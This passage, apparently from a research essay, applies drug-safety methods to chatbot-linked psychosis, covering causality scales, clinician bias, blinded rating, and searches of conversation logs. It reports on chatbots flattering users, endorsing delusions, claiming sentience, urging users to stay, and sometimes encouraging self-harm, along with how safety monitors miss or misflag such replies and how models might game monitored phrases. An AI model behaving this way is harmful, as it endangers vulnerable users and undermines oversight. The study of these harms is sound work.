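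A single conversation may not show everything the patient told the chatbot. Shah and Morrin found nothing in their patient's transcript asking ChatGPT to be so supportive, but they note that he could have asked in another chat. Assessors should ask for every conversation from the weeks before the first symptom, along with custom instructions and saved memories. Without these, they might mistake a response to an earlier message for something the chatbot introduced.

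### How well assessors agree

In early testing, the Naranjo scale substantially improved agreement between assessors. In *A Method for Estimating the Probability of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Naranjo, Busto and colleagues, 1981), two physicians and four pharmacists judged 63 cases. Pairs of assessors agreed on 38% to 63% of cases without the scale and 83% to 92% with it. Kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, rose from 0.21–0.40 to 0.69–0.86.

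Later studies found less agreement. In *Evaluation of the Reproducibility of the Naranjo Adverse Drug Reaction Probability Scale* (Liang, Borgundvaag and colleagues, 2014), four people rescored 24 published case reports without seeing the original scores. All four matched the published score in only five reports. Chatbot cases may be just as hard to score consistently, since outsiders know most of them only from a published account.

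The choice of tool can matter as much as the choice of assessor. Gallagher and colleagues developed the Liverpool tool, a flowchart, to replace Naranjo's scale. Seven assessors used both tools on the same 80 cases, giving 560 verdicts per tool. They called the reaction "definite" 12 times with the Naranjo scale and 258 times with the flowchart. In *Imputation of adverse drug reactions*, Varallo, Planeta and colleagues (2017) compared ten methods on 44 hospital cases and also noted that results vary with the method.

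The Liverpool tool did worse when other researchers tested it. Mouton, Mehta and colleagues (2017), in *Interrater agreement of two adverse drug reaction causality assessment methods*, compared it with the WHO-UMC system on 48 cases in South Africa. Pairs of assessors agreed on 34 cases with the WHO-UMC categories (kappa 0.61) and on 22 with the Liverpool flowchart (kappa 0.27). The assessors had more experience with overall judgement than with the flowchart, which may explain some of the difference. With both tools, one assessor leaned towards "probable", another towards "possible" and a third towards "unlikely".

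Much of the disagreement was about other possible causes. In Mouton and colleagues' study, the odds that a clinician judged underlying disease to be an unlikely explanation were about five times the odds that a pharmacist did. Naranjo's team had also found that their assessors disagreed most about other causes. This is usually the hardest question in chatbot cases, and a psychiatrist and an AI researcher might well disagree on it as much as clinicians and pharmacists do.

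Assessing single cases remains difficult even with AI assistance. Lopez, Boccia and Sessa (2026), in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Causality Assessment (MARCA) of Individual Case Safety Reports in Pharmacovigilance*, used language models to prepare evidence on 1,562 drug-event pairs, which a person then scored on the Naranjo scale. The final category matched the experts' verdict in 79.4% of pairs. On the question about other possible causes, raw agreement was 85.4%, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.27. A junior assessor worked on both sets of scores, which may have made them more alike. The system's rules classed every psychiatric disorder as a subjective symptom, so psychosis would not earn the point for objective evidence that Hariri awarded.

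High agreement would not prove that the assessors were right. They might all make the same mistake if they had read the same news stories, which is one reason to hide the person's chatbot use from them during part of the assessment.

### What a chatbot scale would need to ask

Nobody appears to have published a causality scale for chatbot harms. The closest thing is a scheme that classifies the chatbot's role in each case as catalyst, amplifier, coauthor or object. Bergson and colleagues report that their two raters agreed on 83.3% of these classifications, but say that the rating system has not been clinically validated. The scheme also cannot replace a causality scale, because a rater who calls a chatbot an amplifier has already decided that it made the illness worse.

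Experience with liver injury suggests that a specialised scale for chatbot harms would be worth building. LiverTox cites a study of 225 suspected cases of liver injury in which two reviewers agreed on 45% of cases using the Naranjo scale (kappa 0.17) and 72% using the liver-specific RUCAM scale (kappa 0.71). RUCAM has specific criteria for how soon the injury should appear, how fast it should fade and which other diagnoses to exclude. Nobody yet knows the equivalent time limits for chatbot harms, so the first version of a chatbot scale would have to collect the facts in a standard form.

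| Question | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Is the event a first illness, a relapse, a refusal of treatment or a dangerous act? | Clinical notes |
| Which came first, heavy use or a change in sleep, mood or behaviour? | Account data, relatives' messages, sleep trackers |
| Who first raised the belief, and what did the chatbot reply? | All conversations from the weeks before onset |
| Did symptoms change after a change in use or model that the illness did not cause? | Hours of use, version history |
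| What else changed when the person stopped or resumed? | Dates of medicines, drug use and admission |
| Could something else explain the event without the chatbot? | Drug tests, psychiatric history, long-term follow-up |

The scale could borrow questions about hours and intensity of use from existing surveys. The survey in *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences* covers how often and how recently people used AI and how long their sessions typically lasted. An assessor would need these answers separately for the weeks before and after the first symptom, since only the earlier use could have contributed to the onset.

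Assessors should record "unknown" separately from "no" and should not add the answers into a total until someone has tested how much weight each one deserves. Researchers could test this with a sham exposure, giving assessors the records of patients with new psychosis and asking whether a chatbot contributed in some cases and whether a music app did in others, with similar dates and hours of use. If assessors rated the music app a "possible" cause nearly as often as the chatbot, the scale would mostly be measuring how common both products are.

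## Reducing clinicians' confirmation bias

A psychiatrist's expectations can shape a case before anyone scores it on a causality scale. Suppose a psychiatrist reads about "AI psychosis" and starts asking psychotic patients about chatbots, but not patients with other illnesses. She notes the positive answers, concludes that a chatbot contributed to several of the illnesses, and publishes the most striking case. Colleagues read her article and begin asking the same question. The published evidence would grow even if chatbots had harmed nobody and every doctor was honest.

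### How expectation becomes evidence

If doctors ask psychotic patients about chatbot use more often than they ask other patients, medical records can show a false association between chatbots and psychosis. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 patients with psychosis and 1,000 with depression, and half of each group use chatbots. Doctors ask 80% of the psychotic patients about chatbots and 20% of the depressed ones. The notes then mention chatbot use for 400 psychotic patients and 100 depressed ones. A researcher who counts every patient without such a note as a non-user would calculate an odds ratio of 6, when the true figure is 1. Uneven asking could also help explain why first episodes made up 61% of the hospital cases that Dolan reported on, because doctors usually take a fuller history from patients who have never been psychotic before.

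Biased recording makes this worse. If doctors write down 90% of the positive answers from psychotic patients but only half of those from depressed patients, for whom the answer seems irrelevant, the odds ratio rises to 10.7.

A clinician's knowledge of the exposure can also change the diagnosis, an effect epidemiologists call diagnostic-suspicion bias. A doctor who hears that a patient talks to ChatGPT for six hours a night may probe for strange beliefs, and may call a borderline belief a delusion. The same doctor may not ask those questions if the patient spends six hours a night on chess problems.

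Karthik Sarma, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), has a patient who takes a lot of showers when becoming manic. Sarma tells López González in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that the showers are a symptom of the mania, not its cause. If the same patient sent a chatbot hundreds of messages a night, a doctor who had read about "AI psychosis" might well blame the chatbot for the mania.

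Publication bias can then skew the sample of cases that doctors have already attributed to chatbots. Suppose the chatbot endorsed the patient's delusion in 500 of 1,000 such cases. If doctors write up 10% of those 500 cases and 1% of the rest, journals will contain 50 cases with endorsement and 5 without. Endorsement would appear in 91% of published cases, compared with 50% of the original 1,000.

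### What clinicians have reported

The best-known clinical series began as a social media post. In August 2025 Keith Sakata, a research psychiatrist at UCSF, wrote that he had seen a dozen people hospitalised after "losing touch with reality because of AI", according to AHCJ's *Health Journalism Glossary*. The patients were isolated young and middle-aged adults. Sakata was more cautious in an interview with Mashable, saying that AI may not cause psychosis but can "supercharge vulnerabilities".

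The 12 patients came from Sakata's own clinical work, not from a systematic search of the hospital's admissions. Slow Boring's *Chatbots may not be causing psychosis, but they’re probably making it worse* mentions that he also tests language models for dangerous replies and advises on their safety, so he had more reason than most psychiatrists to ask about chatbots. That experience may have helped him recognise real cases that colleagues missed, but it may also have made him quicker to blame a chatbot. To tell which, other researchers would need to know how many psychotic patients he treated that year, how many he asked about chatbots, and what those outside the 12 answered.

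In January 2026 *The New York Times* published the experiences of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (2026) summarises them as overwhelmingly negative, though some clinicians also described benefits, such as practising skills. A psychologist at Vanderbilt University Medical Center reported seven patients in one year whose delusions had escalated after long conversations with AI. Becker's summary gives no sampling method or response rate, and clinicians with dramatic cases may be overrepresented because they have more to tell a reporter.

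One of the examples does include a denominator. In the previous year, a forensic psychiatrist in Sacramento had evaluated about 30 people facing violent felony charges, and judged that AI had intensified delusional thinking in two of them before the crimes. That is about 7%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1% to 22%. Even this figure applies only to defendants already referred for psychiatric evaluation.

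The same patient may also appear in several of these collections. Another of the newspaper's examples is a healthcare worker on ADHD medication who believed that her dead brother was communicating with her. She closely resembles Pierre and colleagues' Ms. A, who was treated at UCSF and so could also be one of Sakata's 12. A reader of all three accounts might count one patient three times.

Surveys of clinicians produce different results with different samples. The Society of Digital Psychiatry received 97 responses from its members in January and February 2026, and one in three respondents had encountered "AI psychosis", according to JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results*. People who join such a society are unusually interested in the subject. The American Psychological Association surveyed a random sample of licensed psychologists in April 2026.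 According to the medical site epocrates, among respondents who described their patients' chatbot use, 15% reported distorted thinking or delusions in patients, and 68% said that patients had felt supported or validated.

Random selection did not remove the bias, because only 6.3% of the invited psychologists (1,242 of more than 19,700) completed the survey. If psychologists who had seen such delusions were three times as likely to respond as those who had not, the true share who had seen them would be just under 6%. The survey also counted psychologists rather than patients, so a psychologist with one such patient among 200 counts as much as one with ten.

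### Early reports that proved right and wrong

Clinicians can fairly reply that early case reports have often been right, and that waiting for better evidence can do harm. In the early 1990s, for example, the FDA received reports of suicidal thoughts and behaviour in people taking the antidepressant Prozac. The manufacturer searched its controlled trials and found no excess. More than a decade later, a combined analysis of antidepressant trials in children and adolescents did find an excess. In a briefing document, the FDA (2006) called this "the first systematic demonstration of a causal link". The finding supported what some doctors had long believed, at least for young patients.

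Doctors also suspected that isotretinoin caused bowel disease, but patients' records showed no increase in risk, as described earlier. When the first reports appeared, nobody could have told from the case descriptions alone which of the two suspicions would prove correct.

Clinicians have good reason to ask patients about chatbots after seeing early reports, since asking takes little effort and might help the patient, but these reports are a poor basis for telling the public that chatbots cause psychosis.

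### The Columbia reclassification

The antidepressant analysis is also the strongest precedent for keeping clinicians' expectations from biasing their psychiatric judgements. The FDA wanted to combine placebo-controlled trials in children, but it did not trust the drug companies' descriptions of the events in them. One company had filed events that suggested suicidality under "emotional lability". Elsewhere, a girl slapping herself in the face was counted as a suicide attempt. The FDA's *Background Information on the Suicidality Classification Project* attributes the problem to psychiatry's lack of standard terms for suicidal behaviour. The agency asked a team at Columbia University to have every event reclassified.

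The companies had searched their trial databases for word fragments such as "overdos", "hang" and "cut", and identified 114 possibly suicidal events. The FDA widened the search to all accidental injuries, overdoses and serious adverse events. This produced 427 events from 25 trials with 4,562 patients aged 6 to 17. The 313 additional events also served as decoys, because a rater reading about a fall or an overdose could not assume that anyone had thought it suicidal.

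Before the review, the FDA and the Columbia team removed from the accounts the name of the drug, the company, the patient's diagnosis, all other medicines and any sign of whether the child had taken the drug or a placebo. They also removed the companies' labels, including whether the company had considered the event serious. Nine outside experts on suicide, none of whom had worked on the trials, classified the events using written definitions. Three experts read each account independently. If they disagreed, they rated it again and then discussed it. If they still could not agree, they classed it as indeterminate.

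All three raters agreed on 366 of the 427 events (86%). Four FDA reviewers who did not specialise in suicide later classified a sample that deliberately included many difficult events, and their classifications matched the experts' for 89% of the events (kappa 0.84). Agreement was far higher than in most studies of causality scales, probably because the raters only had to decide what had happened, not what had caused it.

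The review reclassified 12 events from possibly suicidal to not suicidal, nine of which were self-injury without any wish to die. It reclassified another 26 in the other direction, including one in which an 11-year-old had held a knife to his wrist and threatened to harm himself. The trial records had listed this only as a worsening of his depression. The total number of possibly suicidal events rose from 114 to 128, but the number of suicide attempts fell from 78 to 34 because the companies had applied that label to many events without evidence of suicidal intent.

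In *Office of Drug Safety Cover Memorandum*, Seligman and Trontell (2004) forwarded their FDA colleague Andrew Mosholder's comparison of the risk estimates before and after the review. A risk estimate of 2 means that suicidal events were twice as frequent with the drug as with a placebo. SSRIs are the most common type of antidepressant.

| Trials | Before (95% limits) | After (95% limits) |
|---|---|---|
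| All trials | 1.89 (1.18–3.04) | 1.78 (1.14–2.77) |
| SSRIs for depression | 1.87 (1.10–3.18) | 1.41 (0.84–2.37) |
| Paroxetine | 2.19 (0.92–5.24) | 2.65 (1.00–7.02) |
| Venlafaxine | 1.80 (0.52–6.20) | 4.97 (1.09–22.72) |

The overall estimate hardly changed, but the estimate for SSRIs in depression fell and lost statistical significance. It became significant again, at about 1.7, when the FDA added another trial of fluoxetine in adolescents. The estimates for paroxetine and venlafaxine rose. Every new figure in the table lies within the old confidence limits, so none of these changes is large compared with chance variation.

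Blinding does not explain all of the changes. The earlier analysis counted only events that the companies had flagged and considered serious. The later one dropped 17 of those, mostly because the child's intent was unclear, and added 16 that the companies had considered non-serious and 18 that only the wider search had found. The two analyses also used different statistical methods, but these gave similar results for all trials (1.86 and 1.81) when applied to the same events.

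The raters could also judge only what the trial doctors had written down. Children who took the drug may have had more side effects and so seen their doctors more often, which would have given them more chances to mention suicidal thoughts. Blinding the raters cannot correct for doctors asking one group about suicidal thoughts more often than the other.

### Asking every patient the same questions

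For chatbots, clinics are therefore the first place to reduce this bias. Carroll's *Therapists Should Ask Patients About Their AI Use, New Paper Advises* describes a 2026 article in *JAMA Psychiatry* that urges therapists to ask about AI. If therapists ask only when a patient seems deluded, the bias will grow. A clinic should ask all patients the same questions in the same words, whether they have psychosis, depression, anxiety or any other condition. If five questions take two minutes in total, asking them would take a clinic with 1,000 new patients a year about 33 hours annually.

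Clinical notes on chatbot use should distinguish "no" from "not asked". In the hospital example above, the researcher could then compare only the patients whom doctors had asked. Of these, 400 of the 800 with psychosis and 100 of the 200 with depression used chatbots. Both rates are 50%, so the apparent link between chatbot use and psychosis disappears.

Clinics should also record the answers before anyone forms a view of the cause. Patients could fill in a form before the first interview, or a relative could if the patient is too ill. The form should ask about games, social media and podcasts as well as chatbots, so that neither patients nor staff can tell which answer the researchers care about. Doctors can add details later, with a date, but should leave the original answers unchanged.

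UCSF Magazine's *Can AI Cause Psychosis?* describes a questionnaire for problematic chatbot use that Sarma's group at UCSF is developing. Some questions, such as whether the person has tried to stop and failed, come from screening for gambling and gaming disorders. The new ones cover whether people can still complete tasks without a chatbot, whether they prefer it to family and friends, and whether they believe it has feelings or consciousness.

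Such a questionnaire could help doctors find patients who need help, but its total score would be a poor measure of exposure. A man who has the delusion that ChatGPT has awakened will say that it is conscious, which will raise his score even if he has used it for only ten minutes.

### Blinding raters when the delusion is about the chatbot

Deleting the chatbot from a case account can remove part of the symptom, whereas deleting "paroxetine" from an account of an overdose leaves the overdose unchanged. If a man believes that ChatGPT has chosen him for a mission, for example, deleting ChatGPT from his story removes much of the delusion. Replacing it with "the radio" would create a different case, which raters might judge differently because radios do not reply. This problem would be common, since 46% of the people with delusions in the support-group accounts believed that the AI was conscious.

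The editor can still hide the chatbot's name and version in most cases, and for some questions that is enough. If researchers are testing whether one version contributed to more delusions than another, raters can know that every case involved a chatbot, as long as they cannot tell which version. The editor would also have to replace calendar dates with day numbers, because an informed rater would associate "late April 2025" with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. Quotations may need paraphrasing, since some raters will recognise a chatbot's style.

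To judge whether any chatbot contributed, raters would need a different procedure, in which they see the file in stages. They would first receive the psychiatric history, sleep, medicines, drug use and dates of symptoms, with the delusion described only as "grandiose" or "persecutory". They would record the diagnosis, the date of onset and whether the known causes could explain the illness. They would learn that the patient had used a chatbot heavily only after recording these judgments. Suppose they decide that sleep loss or drugs could explain 60 of 100 cases, but reduce this to 40 after learning about the chatbot. Those 20 reversals would directly measure the raters' bias, because nothing about the patients' sleep or drug use has changed.

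A separate group could read the conversations without knowing what happened to the users, and rate whether the chatbot introduced, endorsed or challenged a false belief. Some conversations should come from heavy users who stayed well. Otherwise, the raters would know that every user had become ill, and might see ordinary politeness as dangerous.

Using several raters helps only if they make different mistakes. If each of three raters wrongly blames the chatbot in 20% of cases, and their errors are independent, the majority will be wrong in about 10%. If all three are wrong about the same cases, the majority will still be wrong in 20%. A panel should therefore include people who doubt that chatbots cause delusions as well as people who suspect it, and they should submit their ratings before discussing the cases.

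Decoy cases, like the music-app cases suggested earlier for testing a causality scale, can show how often a panel blames the wrong thing. They could come from people with psychosis who never used a chatbot but spent similar hours on games or online forums. Every file should call the exposure "the activity" to hide which cases involved a chatbot, and researchers should also ask the raters to guess which ones did. If half of 100 files are decoys, a rater who is only guessing will usually get between 40 and 60 right, so a score of 90 would show that the blinding had failed for that rater.

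## Searching conversation logs for unreported harm

Every case described so far is known because somebody noticed it and told someone else. In active surveillance, investigators instead search existing records for harm. For drugs, these are usually hospital and insurance records, which show who fell ill but only roughly how much of a drug each person took. Chatbot companies, by contrast, hold the conversations but rarely learn whether the user later went to hospital or recovered. Each company also sees only its own product, so if someone switched from ChatGPT to Gemini halfway through an episode, each company would have only part of the record.

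Log searches could find people who would never complain. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. Two of the four researchers worked at Anthropic. They found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations in which Claude risked distorting their beliefs or taking over their decisions. A company that looked only at thumbs-down ratings would tend to miss those conversations.

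As disturbing conversations with ChatGPT multiplied, OpenAI's investigations team was searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*.

### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives estimates for three kinds of distress. The numbers of people in the table are based on an assumed 800 million weekly users.

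| Signs in the conversation | Share of weekly users | People per week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05%, including implicit signs of suicidal thoughts |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

Some people show more than one kind of distress, so the rows cannot be added together.

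To produce these figures, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of distress looks like in a conversation, had outside clinicians review them, and estimated how often real conversations matched. Its post did not include the guides, the number of conversations examined, or the detection method's error rate. OpenAI warned that the estimates might "change materially" as its methods improved. Participating clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether ChatGPT's replies were appropriate, but this agreement rate does not measure how well OpenAI identified users who were ill.

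The 560,000 figure is not a count of people with chatbot-associated delusions. It could include someone who has had schizophrenia for 20 years and mentions hearing voices, even if ChatGPT replied sensibly. Some people would have shown the same signs without any chatbot, so the figure has to be compared with background rates. Others may have been writing fiction or asking about a relative, if OpenAI's screening missed some of those conversations.

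Converting a weekly figure to a yearly one also requires knowing how many people appear in it repeatedly. If 560,000 people showed signs each week, the yearly total could be anywhere from 560,000 (the same people every week) to about 29 million (different people every week).

By February 2026 ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). At the October rate, about 630,000 of them would show possible signs of psychosis or mania each week. The actual number could have been higher or lower, because OpenAI had since changed its default model and safeguards.

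### Why most alarms can be false

Even a very accurate detector for a rare problem can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Its sensitivity is the share of true cases that it flags, and its specificity is the share of everyone else that it does not flag. Suppose 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a detector has a sensitivity of 90%. Among a million users, it would flag 630 of the 700 true cases.

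| Specificity | True cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 630 | 9,993 | 6% |
| 99.9% | 630 | 999 | 39% |
| 99.99% | 630 | 100 | 86% |

At 99% specificity, the detector would flag about 8.5 million of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, far more than any staff could check. The small OpenAI team that reads disturbing chats already cannot keep up, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

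False alarms distort prevalence estimates too. If OpenAI's 0.07% is simply the share of users that its system flagged, the specificity must be at least about 99.93%, because a less specific detector would flag more people than that by mistake. Analysts who know a detector's error rates can correct the flagged share:

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

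With a flagged share of 0.07% and a sensitivity of 90%, a specificity of 99.99% gives a true share of 0.067%, or about 530,000 people. A specificity of 99.95% gives 0.022%, or about 180,000. Lowering the specificity by 0.04 percentage points therefore cuts the estimate by about two-thirds. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that it must accept some false positives, but does not say whether it corrected for them.

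Staff can measure false alarms by reading a random sample of flagged conversations. Missed cases are much harder to find by sampling, because in this example only about one unflagged user in 14,000 is a missed case. An easier check is to see whether the detector flagged users whose crises the company learned about in some other way. Anthropic has procedures for safety concerns that come from users or third parties rather than from its automated detection. If 50 such reports described real crises and the detector had flagged only 20 of those users, its sensitivity for that group would be 40%. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) describes the kind of failure that this check should reveal.

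A detector that checks each message separately is also more likely to wrongly flag heavy users, because they send more messages. Suppose it wrongly flags one message in 1,000, with independent errors. Someone who sends 20 messages in a week has a 2% chance of at least one false alarm that week, and someone who sends 200 has an 18% chance. Heavy use would then appear strongly linked to psychosis even if the two were unrelated. Analysts can avoid this by checking the same number of randomly chosen messages for every user.

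A detector designed to offer help is also a poor tool for measuring how common a harm is. When Anthropic's suicide and self-harm classifier flags a conversation, Claude's website shows a banner with helplines. The classifier is designed to flag fictional scenarios about suicide too. That is sensible when a mistake only leads to an unnecessary banner, but a count of banners would greatly overstate the number of people at risk.

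### Anthropic's search of Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues examined about 1.5 million Claude conversations from a single week in December 2025. A small language model first discarded irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical work, and a larger model rated the rest on scales from "none" to "severe". In tests, the small model kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations. The researchers did not read raw conversations without permission and worked from summaries of groups of similar conversations instead.

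Sharma and colleagues found that Claude's replies had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076% of conversations, which Anthropic summarizes as about 1 in 1,300. This figure is close to OpenAI's 0.07%, but the two measure different things. OpenAI counted users who showed signs of illness, regardless of how ChatGPT replied, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations in which Claude confirmed a delusional belief or made up information. Their count can therefore include healthy users who received made-up information. They also found signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis, in about 1 in 300 conversations, but that category includes much more than psychosis.

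The larger model's rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but a moderate case rated as severe also counts as within one level. Such errors can inflate the counts of rare categories. If moderate cases were ten times as common as severe ones, rating 5% of the moderate cases as severe would increase the severe count by half.

In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, users appeared to have actually adopted a distorted belief, for example by acting on it. The researchers consider this a probable lower bound, because people who act on a false belief may never come back to tell Claude. However, false alarms would inflate the figure, and a detector that wrongly flagged only 0.02% of all conversations would produce 300 of the 720.

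The researchers looked further back using conversations that users had submitted as feedback. The share of these with moderate or severe potential to distort beliefs, values or actions seemed to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. This rise overlaps in time with the cluster of delusions in the support-group accounts, and OpenAI's update to GPT-4o cannot explain it because these conversations were with Claude. But users choose whether to send feedback, and the kind of person who does so may have changed during the year. The rise is a reason to repeat the analysis on random samples from each month, if Anthropic still has them.

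### Measuring the chatbot's behavior

In *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, Microsoft researchers propose monitoring specific chatbot behaviors instead of harm itself, for the reasons given earlier. A company can see these behaviors in its logs and change them. Reading only the chatbot's replies also exposes less of what users have confided.

The researchers chose eight behaviors that could plausibly lead to harm and that a rater could recognize in a single reply. In four, the chatbot claims to have consciousness, emotions, a physical body or a human life story. In the other four, it asks the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, presents itself as a substitute for human relationships, promises to agree with the user regardless of the evidence, or helps the user spy on someone.

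Labeled real examples are scarce, so the team generated artificial ones. They wrote prompts designed to provoke each behavior and sent them to several language models, which produced 47,062 usable replies. Another language model then labeled each reply three times for each behavior, and the team kept the majority label. Only 2.7% of these labels were positive, even though the prompts were designed to provoke the behaviors. One person checked 2,959 labels and agreed with 92.4% of them.

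The team then compared four detectors. In the table, precision is the share of flags that were right, and recall means sensitivity. The last column is based on 177 real replies in published excerpts from the chat logs of people who had experienced delusions.

| Detector | How it works | Precision on artificial replies | Recall on artificial replies | Precision on real replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
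| Linear model | A simple formula scores a numerical version of the reply | 76% | 74% | 66% |
| Small neural network | A more complex formula does the same | 80% | 71% | 68% |
| Language-model judge | A large model reads every reply | 80% | 78% | 88% |
| Cascade | The linear model selects likely replies, and the judge has to agree | 86% | 76% | 97% |

The cascade was the most precise method, and on a sample from WildChat, a large public collection of conversations with older OpenAI models, it needed 97.1% fewer calls to the judge than using the judge alone. The researchers did not estimate precision on WildChat, although it is the test set closest to ordinary use, where false alarms matter most. The cascade's precision was lower, about 76%, on conversations with the companion app Replika. Role-play was one difficulty. The judge often flagged Replika for claiming to have a body, and most of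 those replies contained actions written between asterisks, such as a hug.

The researchers also looked for patterns within 705 conversations from *DelusionEval* (2026), a test built from the logs of people whose chatbot conversations were linked to delusions. After a reply in which the chatbot asked the user to stay for the chatbot's sake, the next reply was 7.3 times as likely as average to do the same. For claims of emotion, the figure was 3.6. The researchers think this clustering supports tracking behavior over whole conversations, but it may only show that some conversations contain far more of the behavior than others. If a chatbot claimed emotions in 40% of replies in one conversation in ten, and never in the rest, the average rate would be 4%. The reply after a claim would then be ten times as likely as average to contain another, even if nothing escalated within any conversation.

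Pharmacovigilance exists to detect harm, but these measurements cover only the chatbot's behavior. Nobody has shown that users who receive more of these eight kinds of reply are more likely to become ill. The list also omits agreement with a delusion, probably the behavior that psychiatrists suspect most, because a rater usually cannot recognize it without reading what the user wrote. A monitor for these eight behaviors might record nothing if a chatbot praised a user's worthless mathematical discovery for a month without claiming to be conscious.

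Companies could also train chatbots to avoid the listed phrases without making the chatbots any safer. A similar problem occurred in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial of the late 1980s, where drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack but increased deaths.

### What the volunteers' logs contain

Researchers need to read conversations that went wrong before they can choose which behaviors to monitor. Moore and colleagues did this in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, using 391,562 messages from the 19 volunteers mentioned earlier. About four-fifths of the chats were with GPT-4o. The researchers read samples of the logs, drew up 53 codes for what users and chatbots wrote, and refined these to 28. A language model then applied the codes to every message, with the three preceding messages as context.

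The model labelled 15.5% of users' messages as delusional. The chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages and told users that they or their ideas had grand significance in 37.5%. More than 70% of its messages showed at least one sign of sycophancy, but this total overstates how much flattery there was. One of the signs, which appeared in 36.3% of the chatbot's messages, was summarising what the user had just written, which therapists also do.

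Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help after 56.4% of these messages, and encouraged or assisted self-harm after 9.9%. Conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after other messages. Romantic interest may have kept people talking, or people already in long conversations may have been more likely to express it.

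Like the support-group accounts, these logs cannot show which behaviors are dangerous, because none came from heavy users who stayed well. Many of the volunteers also came through the Human Line Project, so some may be the same people who wrote the accounts in the King's study. If so, the two studies agree partly because they describe the same episodes.

The study shows that some harms are much easier to detect than others. Two researchers read all 81 messages that the model marked as suicidal and confirmed 69 of them. If about half of all the messages came from users, the other 12 were false alarms among nearly 200,000 user messages, a rate of 0.006%. Nobody checked how many suicidal messages the model missed, and users may have hidden their meaning behind euphemisms.

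Delusions are harder to detect. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) tested a similar detector against the majority view of three human raters. It found 80% of the delusional messages that users wrote, and 67% of its flags were right. The raters agreed only moderately with each other (kappa 0.53). If delusions were as common in the test messages as in the volunteers' logs, the detector wrongly flagged about 7% of the other messages. At that rate, only about one flag in 900 would be right in ordinary traffic, where perhaps one message in 10,000 shows signs of delusion. OpenAI's estimate for suicidal planning is therefore probably more reliable than its estimate for psychosis and mania, although its detectors may be much better than the ones described here.

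Moore and colleagues want companies to share anonymised data on harms with independent researchers and health authorities through secure repositories. They ask for data on both confirmed harms and borderline events, which are worrying patterns of use that did not lead to any reported harm. Suppose a company shared 200 confirmed cases, and the chatbot had claimed to be sentient in 150 of them. Researchers could not tell from those cases alone whether the claim helps predict harm. If the chatbot had also made the claim in 145 of 200 borderline cases, the claim would be a poor predictor of which worrying conversations lead to harm.

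Companies would also need to share a random sample of conversations from people with similar hours of use, because borderline cases are not a full comparison group. A detector selects the borderline cases, so they will resemble the confirmed cases in whatever it screens for. If it screens for claims of sentience, nearly every borderline and confirmed case will contain one.

### Linking logs to health records

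A transcript alone can't show how ill someone is. Morrin and colleagues, mostly psychiatrists, write in *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* that two people in very different states of mind can write similar messages, and that the patients at highest risk sometimes say the least. They propose that patients donate transcripts, with consent, and that researchers link these to hospital admissions, changes in medication, detention under mental health law and self-harm.

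Researchers would do better to ask a random sample of users for consent in advance than to ask only after an illness. If they wait, they will miss people who have died, people who are too unwell to agree and many who never connected their illness with a chatbot. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* describes a feature that users already set up in advance. An adult user names another adult, who has to accept the role within a week before the feature becomes active. A company could offer a research panel in the same settings menu. The panel would need to be large, because if one member in 2,000 entered hospital with psychosis each year, 100,000 members would produce only 50 cases a year.

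The company and the hospital can link their records without seeing each other's. The company could send a trusted intermediary each user's contact details and a study number, and the hospital could send each patient's contact details and a separate number. The intermediary would match the people and pass on only the pairs of numbers. Researchers would then join the conversations to the diagnoses inside a secure system that does not let them copy anything out. This would keep the company from learning which of its users had been in a psychiatric hospital.

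Removing names would not make the conversations anonymous. Someone who has talked to a chatbot every night for months will have mentioned details such as a workplace, a street or a sister's divorce, and the sister has not consented to researchers reading about her. Moore and colleagues removed identifying details from their volunteers' logs and still decided not to release them in full. Where possible, researchers should receive measurements, such as hours of use at night or the number of times the chatbot endorsed a belief, and read the text only to check those measurements.

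Stronger privacy protection can make the measurements worse. Privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to one conversation at a time, so they could not follow a belief as it developed over several weeks. The Microsoft team suggests testing detectors on artificial and public conversations so that staff do not routinely read private ones. But the team warns that a detector's estimated probabilities may not hold for a company's real users, and checking them requires someone to read a sample of real conversations. A panel of users who have agreed to have their conversations read would resolve much of this conflict.

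Members would also need to know what happens if researchers find someone in danger. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most*, the company sends conversations about plans to hurt others to human reviewers, who may contact the police, but it does not refer self-harm cases to the police, for privacy reasons. People who expect a visit from the authorities may stop confiding in the chatbot, and researchers would then miss the cases they want to study.

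### When a company monitors its own product

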